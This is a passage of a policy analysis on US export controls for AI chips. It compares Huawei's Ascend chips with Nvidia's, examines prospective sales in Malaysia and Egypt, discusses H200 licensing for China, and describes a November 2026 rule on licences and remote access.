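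China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is just beginning to make HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about one million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers would raise that figure to 11%, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

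The supply of processor dies looks less tight. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a conservative estimate of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend chips need 20,000 or fewer. Huawei is also building its own plants.

Huawei's dies limit the quality of its chips, though. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 square millimetres, than in the 910C, which has two of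 665.

These limits will probably last. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production. Nvidia would be making many times that number by 2028. However, a country that wants a few thousand chips does not need Huawei to match Nvidia, because even 1% of Nvidia's output is enough for many small data centres.

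### Demand inside China

Whether Huawei has chips to sell abroad depends on demand in China. Alibaba and ByteDance have bought the Ascend 950PR, and DeepSeek runs its latest models on the 950 series (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to buy, so more orders go to Huawei.

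Huawei uses many of the chips itself. One of its data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI based this estimate on company statements, data on the chips available, and satellite images of the cooling equipment, which indicate how much power the site can use. If all the chips were 910Cs, there would be about 100,000, but some are older 910Bs, so the real number is probably higher. Another building on the site, due to open in 2028, could reportedly hold 100,000 more.

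A foreign sale of 2,000 chips, the size of Huawei's bid in Egypt, would take about 0.1% of its 2026 output. Huawei could easily make a sale that small for publicity. Orders from the Gulf are much larger. The UAE's preliminary agreement with the United States would allow 500,000 chips a year. If they were all GB300s, they would have the 8-bit computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, more than everything Huawei will make in 2026. Even the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 have slightly more computing power than the Horinger site.

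Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered its older 910B chip to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in quantities of a few thousand at most. It offered remote access to systems in China that used the better 910C, because it did not have enough of those chips to export.

### The Ascend 910C and 950 compared with Nvidia's chips

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions, the 950PR with slower memory and the 950DT with HBM. The table compares them and the 910C with Nvidia's H100 and its Blackwell-generation B300. The B300 is the same basic chip as the GB300 in the Gulf agreements, but the table lists it at the slightly lower speed Epoch AI uses.

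| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| TPP | 12,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 15,832 | 54,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives the speed of a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips as 300,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 781 trillion per chip. The 910C's TPP is therefore 781 × 16 ≈ 12,500. The Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,000 × 4 = 8,000.

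Huawei's new chip, the 950, has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the older 910C, mostly because its dies are smaller, but it is faster at much of the work customers do. Developers increasingly train and run models using 8-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C has no built-in support for this format, so it must process these numbers at its 16-bit speed of 781 trillion operations per second. The 950 can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and twice as many with 4-bit numbers.

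Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027. It also expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs through one fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and delivers almost twice as much computing power. Huawei planned a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s for late 2026. A network of that size cannot let every chip communicate with every other at full speed, so distant chips have to share connections. The system's performance depends on whether programmers can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to assess it.

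Using more chips to match Nvidia's also takes more electricity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 910Cs. The Horinger site has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A GB300 needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling, and does the work of 2.5 H100s on 8-bit numbers, so it uses about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Horinger uses more than two and a half times as much power for the same computing, partly because of its older 910Bs.

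### Where the gap matters and where it does not

How fast a chip runs a trained model depends on the speed of its memory as well as its arithmetic. In the first of two stages, called prefill, the chip processes everything the user has sent. It can work on all the tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each one, so memory speed usually matters more.

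A single 950DT can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so if it runs a model with 100 gigabytes of parameters for one user, it can produce at most 40 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. The limit is 80 for the B300 and only 16 for the 950PR. In practice, a chip serves many users at once and uses each reading of the parameters for all of them, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less, and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

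Price narrows the gap further. Nobody has published an authoritative price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable estimate, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory speed per dollar.

A ministry that wants to run a chatbot or translate documents on its own servers could therefore manage with Ascend chips, though it would pay somewhat more for electricity and have to find engineers who know the system. The gap matters much more to a company that wants to train a leading model. Training uses tens of thousands of chips together for weeks, and at that scale slow chips, network delays and software faults add to one another. The gap would also matter to a large cloud company, because it competes on the cost of each answer and would pay for the extra power at every site.

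### Software and lock-in

Nvidia's customers program its chips with a set of software tools called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

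The best-known example is DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, China's Zhipu AI, that had documented training on Ascend. The true number is probably higher, because at least 40% of the top models came with no indication of what hardware was used.

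Chinese chips seem to be gaining ground in training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is accurate, the chips' software is good enough for a determined company with many engineers, but a Malaysian telecoms operator would need much better software.

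Huawei is trying to make the change easier. It has published much of CANN's code and is connecting Ascend to widely used programs such as PyTorch, for building models, and vLLM, for running them. The 950 can also run code in the same general way as Nvidia's chips, which earlier Ascends could not. Chinese developers who have no choice but to use the chips will find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks CANN could eventually become competitive this way, but estimates that it is still years behind CUDA.

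This affects premise 4 in two ways. Software lock-in now favours Nvidia, since nearly every developer already knows its tools. And if Huawei makes it easy to move programs to Ascend, moving them back will also become easier. A government that runs a standard open model through vLLM on Huawei's chips could buy Nvidia's for its next data centre and keep the same model and most of the same applications. A developer that has spent a year tuning its training code for one maker's chips would lose much more by switching.

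The hardware could tie customers to Huawei more firmly. Huawei's large systems use its own network to connect the chips, so customers have to buy from Huawei again to expand them. Mobile operators with Huawei 4G equipment were in a similar position when they bought 5G. But a data centre operator can install another maker's system in the next building, and users will hardly notice.

There is no direct evidence yet on whether foreign customers would stay with Huawei, because nobody outside China has publicly run a large Ascend system long enough to want to replace it. The closest evidence is from China, where developers who already use Ascend still buy Nvidia chips when they can, which suggests that Huawei's hold on its customers is weak.

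### Chinese models without Chinese chips

Some of the influence American officials fear losing does not depend on hardware. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which run on Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that use of open-weight models is growing, and that popular ones have started running on Chinese chips inside China.

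Huawei already sells cloud and AI services in Latin America without its newest chips. A Chinese provider can also serve foreign customers from data centres in China, if those customers accept the network delay and are willing to send their data there.

A country could buy only American chips and still build its public services on Chinese models, and a buyer of Ascend chips could still use American models over the internet. Counting chip sales therefore misses much of the competition over models, and winning a chip contract does less to keep a country on American AI than the phrase "American rails" implies.

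### The American warning against using Ascend chips

Huawei's potential customers also have to consider US law. BIS's guidance of 13 May 2025, that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break US rules, rests on three steps:

1. An advanced Chinese chip is probably the product of American software, technology or manufacturing equipment. The foreign direct product rule then makes it subject to US regulations, even if it has never left China.
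2. Producing the chip for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, would have required a US licence. BIS presumes that nobody obtained one, so that someone has already broken the rules.
3. A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, service or use an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. The guidance gives buyers that knowledge.

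BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do. Others can face penalties that include fines, prison and the loss of access to American goods. BIS's reasoning has no geographical limit, and it did not change when the agency softened its wording.

The teardown of the 910C supports the second step, since the chip contained TSMC dies and Korean memory that Huawei could not lawfully have bought. The Ascend 950 was not on BIS's list and relies much more on Chinese dies and memory. But SMIC's plants contain American equipment, so the argument probably applies to the 950 too.

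BIS can do little about the hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips in China. A foreign telecoms company is more exposed, because it may want Nvidia chips for its other data centres and buys American software and network equipment. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) points out that no government has yet openly refused to follow the guidance.

The warning makes Huawei's sales abroad harder to interpret. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Huawei had spent more than a year trying without success to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Buyers may have found the chips poor or scarce, or they may have wanted them but feared American penalties. If fear was the reason, the vacuum argument is stronger than Huawei's sales suggest, because buyers could start ordering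 once Washington stopped threatening them or a large buyer ignored the threat and went unpunished.

### Malaysia

On 19 May 2025, six days after the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to use Ascend servers on a national scale. The project would use 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 and a model from DeepSeek. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the announcement as proof that the whole Chinese package of chips and models had arrived. The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The trade ministry said the project was a private company's initiative that the government had neither developed nor endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

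The second plan was larger and did come from the government. On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a system, budgeted at 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), to keep sensitive national data under its own control. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* names state-linked Telekom Malaysia as the project's manager. The chip under evaluation was the 910C, which the American guidance had named. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear.

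Malaysia was considering Huawei chips while it could still buy Nvidia chips without a US licence, which became necessary only in November. A licence refusal therefore cannot explain the government's interest, but fear of one might, since the press had reported draft US rules for Malaysia in July 2025. The government may also have wanted to avoid depending on any one foreign supplier. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia does not want to be merely a consumer of foreign technology. Сизов (2026) reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that, according to one person familiar with the discussions, the government regarded the decision as purely commercial.

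In late October Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Anwar and asked him to include American companies in the project. By 9 December Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Washington offered $50 million towards the American system. IBM would lead the group building that system, which would include Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and US chip controls would not affect the system.

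Rubio argued that a country that allows Chinese companies into its telecoms networks should also allow American ones. Malaysia was reportedly unhappy with the request but inclined to agree. The original plan had put everything on one platform, so officials still had to work out how two systems could operate together and which government data, including secret data, each would hold.

The outcome so far is a compromise that neither side of the debate predicted. Huawei may still get its first foreign government customer despite the American warning, and this could not be blamed on an American refusal. But a few weeks of diplomacy and an offer worth about a tenth of the project's cost were apparently enough to bring Nvidia back in. Anwar has since accepted the new licences for American companies while objecting to limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to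 US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

### How many chips the Malaysian budget could buy

Suppose that Malaysia had spent the entire $494 million on Huawei's system. Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 is for the 950DT, but it is a usable guess for the 910C too. If every dollar went on chips:

$494 million ÷ $20,000 = 24,700 chips

A data centre also needs a building, power equipment, cooling and a network. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100 equivalents, or about $79,000 each. At that rate:

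- $494 million ÷ $79,000 ≈ 6,250 H100 equivalents
- 6,250 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 7,900 chips

| | All spent on chips | Costs as at Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910Cs | 24,700 | 7,900 |
| Share of Huawei's 2026 output | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of its 910Cs in 2026 | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Total TPP | 309 million | 99 million |

The lower number is more realistic but may still be too high, because the budget presumably also has to cover software and staff. Either way, Huawei could supply Malaysia with little effect on its Chinese customers. Ten projects of the same size would take about 5% of Huawei's 2026 output at Horinger's costs, or 16% if all the money went on chips.

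Power would not be much of an obstacle. At Horinger's rate of power use per chip, 7,900 chips would draw about 13 megawatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $11 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the project.

Later supply is more doubtful because Huawei makes the 910C with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a stockpile that should run out in 2026. Malaysia might therefore be unable to buy more of the same chips in 2028. If so, it would have to move to a newer Ascend, and its orders would compete with those of Chinese buyers for the supply of Chinese HBM.

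The Diffusion Rule's cap would have mattered little to this project, as the last row of the table shows. Malaysia's allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027. An Nvidia system as powerful as the Huawei one would have used an eighth of that, or two fifths on the higher estimate. The cap could have limited Malaysia's large commercial data centres, but the only buyer there known to have seriously considered Huawei on a national scale wanted far less than the cap allowed.

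### Egypt

Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Huawei had bid on the Egyptian government's tender for AI data centres. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) lists the chips in the bid as 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run the models. Huawei proposed to finish within 12 months. The centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*.

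This is a very small order. Even if all 2,008 chips were 950s, their combined TPP would be about 16 million, about the same as 1,000 H100s. For 4-bit calculations, 300 B300s could do the same work. If the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders applied to Egypt, the rule would have let a single buyer there import more than 16 million TPP in a year without a licence. Egypt is in country group D:4, as is Saudi Arabia.

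The State Department seems to have taken Huawei's bid to build AI data centres in Egypt seriously. It began putting together a rival bid with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). A completed sale would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced chips, and other governments could see from Egypt's experience whether the systems worked and whether Washington punished the buyer.

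President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in early September and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi to expand cooperation on AI. After he left, Egypt's communications minister met American data centre developers, and the country soon announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) sees this as a sign that China's technology ties in the region are broad but shallow.

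The announced $1 billion must cover only the building or a first phase, because filling 200 megawatts would take about 100,000 GB300s, and at $40,000 each the chips alone would cost $4 billion. The new data centre is also far larger than the ones in Huawei's bid and does not necessarily replace them, so Egypt could still buy from Huawei as well.

The Egyptian government needs a US licence to buy AI chips, but its applications carry the same presumption of approval as those of Saudi buyers. As in Malaysia, Huawei was competing for a customer that American companies were able to supply, but the US government had not organised an offer until a Chinese one appeared. This supports the companies' advice to sell more actively abroad, but not the claim that licence requirements drive buyers to Huawei.

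### Latin America

In June 2026 Mark Chen, the president of Huawei Cloud in Latin America, told the South China Morning Post that the company was studying whether to run Ascend 950s in its cloud and AI services there. He gave no date and said the 950 was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China.

Under this plan Huawei would keep the chips and rent out computing power, so a Brazilian company could try them without buying hardware or hiring specialists. A customer that only sends questions to a model might not even know which chips it runs on. That would remove most of the software problem that has held Huawei back. But Huawei would have to pay for the data centres itself and fill them with chips it could sell immediately in China, and customers renting by the month could leave at short notice.

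## Chip sales to China itself: the H20 and the H200

Huawei sells nearly all its AI chips in China, and Nvidia's main argument for being allowed to compete there is that Huawei will otherwise have the market to itself. Huawei could then spend the profits on better chips and sell those in countries like Malaysia and Egypt. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar case in July 2025, saying that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted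 China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 controls. Its total processing performance (TPP) is only about 15% of the H100's, which kept it below the limits, but its memory is faster than the H100's. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments.

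The government soon changed its mind. Nvidia announced on 14 July that officials had promised to grant licences, and the government issued the first ones in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from these sales. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

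| | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 |
| Limit in the January 2026 rule | Below 21,000 | Below 6.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It beats the 950DT at most work, but the two are about equal on 4-bit numbers, because the H200 has to process those at its 8-bit speed.

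### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into the regulations on 15 January. For chips below both limits in the table that were already on sale in the United States, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

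- **American buyers:** The exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume:** The total TPP sent to China and Macau may be at most half of what the company has shipped to American customers in the same product since its launch.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there and confirm the chip's specifications.
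- **Users:** The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, who must not get remote access either. The buyer needs procedures for screening its customers.
- **Remote users:** The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- **Model weights:** A cloud provider may not pass on weights trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

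The volume limit has the same weakness as the Diffusion Rule's percentage limits, because it rises with American sales even if the risk is no smaller. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, but not where it goes next. For that, BIS relies mainly on the Chinese buyer's own screening, since US officials can inspect little in China without Beijing's cooperation. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis described a heated debate over whether the conditions were too weak or so strict that they made sales practically impossible.

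Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. There the laboratory can test them and, as Technopolis News explains, the government can collect its 25% as a tariff. The administration may have chosen a tariff because the law bans licence fees.

The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Malaysia. The rule also required exporters to name remote users of chips in China, while a Malaysian cloud company could rent the same chips to Chinese customers without telling BIS.

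### How many chips China got

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that normally stay confidential. The records show requests to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

| Stage | Number of chips |
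|---|---|
| Companies requested | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Shipped by 11 May 2026 | None, according to the records |
| ByteDance and Tencent received by mid-August | About 20,000 |
| Nvidia sold from August to October | About 80,000, if each cost $30,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate from Nvidia's revenue. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the H200 and related chips brought in $2.4 billion in China that quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. By this estimate, Nvidia sold less than a tenth as many chips as BIS had approved. The approved chips together would have had about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

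The sales also started late. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). When deliveries picked up in August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why or say whether it would start again (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

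The records also raised doubts about how carefully BIS had checked the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, and all four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some approved buyers were added to that list only after the licences were granted. Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found their offices empty. Yet the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application from Nvidia and AMD.

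Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than six months and that the approvals came with strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. That shows BIS limited the number of chips, but not that it knew who the buyers were.

### Beijing's instructions to buy Chinese chips

China began discouraging purchases almost as soon as the United States allowed them. In August 2025, a month after summoning Nvidia over the H20's security, officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders were offended by Lutnick's remark that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips. In September, regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip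 made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips.

Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter before the licence requirement. US officials had started issuing licences by then, so the requirement cannot explain most of the continued low sales. But the H20 was an unusually weak chip, and some customers may have been waiting for a better one.

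The H200 is a better test, because Huawei had nothing as good for most purposes. Chinese customs officials were nevertheless reportedly under orders to block it in January 2026. Beijing later began issuing import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission to buy up to 100,000 H200s, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

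Regulators told the companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. This fit both governments' rules, because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, while the city is outside the mainland's customs territory. However, Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the chips, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out.

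### Does American refusal strengthen Huawei?

Beijing's restrictions undermine the simplest version of Nvidia's argument. If China limits purchases of American chips even when they are available, Huawei will have a partly protected home market whatever Washington does, so some of its growth would have happened even without US export controls.

Nvidia's supporters can reply that if Washington refuses to sell chips to China, it still guarantees Huawei customers and revenue that Beijing could not guarantee alone. Chinese companies clearly wanted more American chips than their government let in, and some got exceptions, which would not help them if Washington refused all sales. Huawei could then charge more, and Chinese memory makers could build new plants knowing that Huawei's customers had few alternatives. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026),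 Chinese experts say that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in discouraging controls, but the reasoning is plausible.

Beijing's restrictions may be partly a reaction to American ones. Washington cut off chips to China in 2022 and again in April 2025, so Beijing has good reason not to depend on American chips. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and would probably have favoured its own chipmakers to some extent even without American controls.

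Extra customers help Huawei less while a memory shortage limits its output. More orders bring higher prices and more engineers working on its software, but not more memory this year. H200 sales would therefore mostly have added to China's total supply of AI chips instead of replacing Ascend chips, which is a good reason to refuse them. That reason will weaken if Chinese memory production grows as planned, because Huawei could then make more chips to fill extra orders.

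### Bills to put American buyers first or block sales

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that American customers were not short of chips, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. The January rule has a similar condition on American orders, but BIS can remove it without Congress's approval.

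Two other bills would restrict sales more directly. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would bar the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing chips better than those China could already buy. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review individual chip sales and block them, as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. If the review works like the one for arms sales, the President could veto a decision to block a sale, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

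These ideas gained support in November 2026, when Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The resignation lasted 11 days (Betz, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports to China (AsiaOne, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, are already investigating Nvidia's sales and the licensing (MLex, *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*).

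### Countries with no chip industry to protect

Beijing turned away good chips because it wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Malaysia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have no AI chip industry of comparable size, so they have no similar reason to refuse Nvidia. China's case is therefore poor evidence that other countries would turn down American chips. It is also poor evidence that refusing to sell to those countries would create new competitors there, since a Malaysian company that cannot buy from Nvidia has no large local chipmaker to buy from instead.

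Sales to China could still affect third countries by changing how many chips Huawei has left to export. In the short run, the effect may be the opposite of what Nvidia predicts. If Chinese companies could fill their data centres with H200s, Huawei would have more Ascend chips to sell in Malaysia or Egypt, but Beijing has kept most H200s out. Nvidia's prediction is about later years, when Huawei might have used its Chinese revenue to build better chips in much larger numbers, so it cannot be tested with sales up to late 2026.

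Third countries can also see that the supply was unreliable, since Washington changed the terms three times in 20 months and then Nvidia stopped shipping. Microsoft's warning that customers look elsewhere when they doubt future supply could therefore apply even to a government that can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants today.

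## The rule of November 2026: licences for five countries and limits on remote access

Two days after Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, a new US rule made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. They have also needed one to supply any data centre abroad that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. As an "interim final rule", it binds companies immediately, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Like other recent US documents, it uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI.

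According to the BIS (2026) press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

### Licences for the five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the choice of countries by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The new requirement mainly affects local companies and foreign ones that are neither Chinese nor American, as the example of Malaysia shows:

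| Buyer of AI chips in Malaysia | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| American company | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Malaysian, Japanese or German company | No licence | Licence |
| Company with a Chinese parent | Licence | Licence |

A company counts as American if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Sales within a country need a licence too, so a dealer in Kuala Lumpur must apply for one before selling Nvidia servers to another Malaysian company. Little changed for Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the other countries where BIS has required licences since 2023.

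Licence applications and monthly reports should give BIS a running record of who buys AI chips in the five countries. BIS had no such record while Megaspeed was importing chips into Malaysia. The record will not include chips that arrived earlier, unless someone resells them or BIS asks about them when it reviews a new application.

The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Its list of possible penalties includes restrictions on those countries' exports to the United States, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export rules. Import restrictions could be a serious threat to Malaysia, which sells the United States goods worth about 100 billion ringgit ($25 billion), according to Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim.

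### When renting out chips requires a licence

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule does not redefine cloud computing as an export. It controls the shipment of the chips according to who will use them:

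1. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. In US export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability.
2. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator, or whoever else transfers the chips to the new use, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.
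3. BIS reviews each application case by case.

The location of the data centre makes no difference as long as it is abroad. An operator in Tokyo or Frankfurt needs a licence for a large contract with Alibaba, just as one in Johor does. The exemption for American companies applies only to the licence requirement for the five countries, so it does not cover these contracts.

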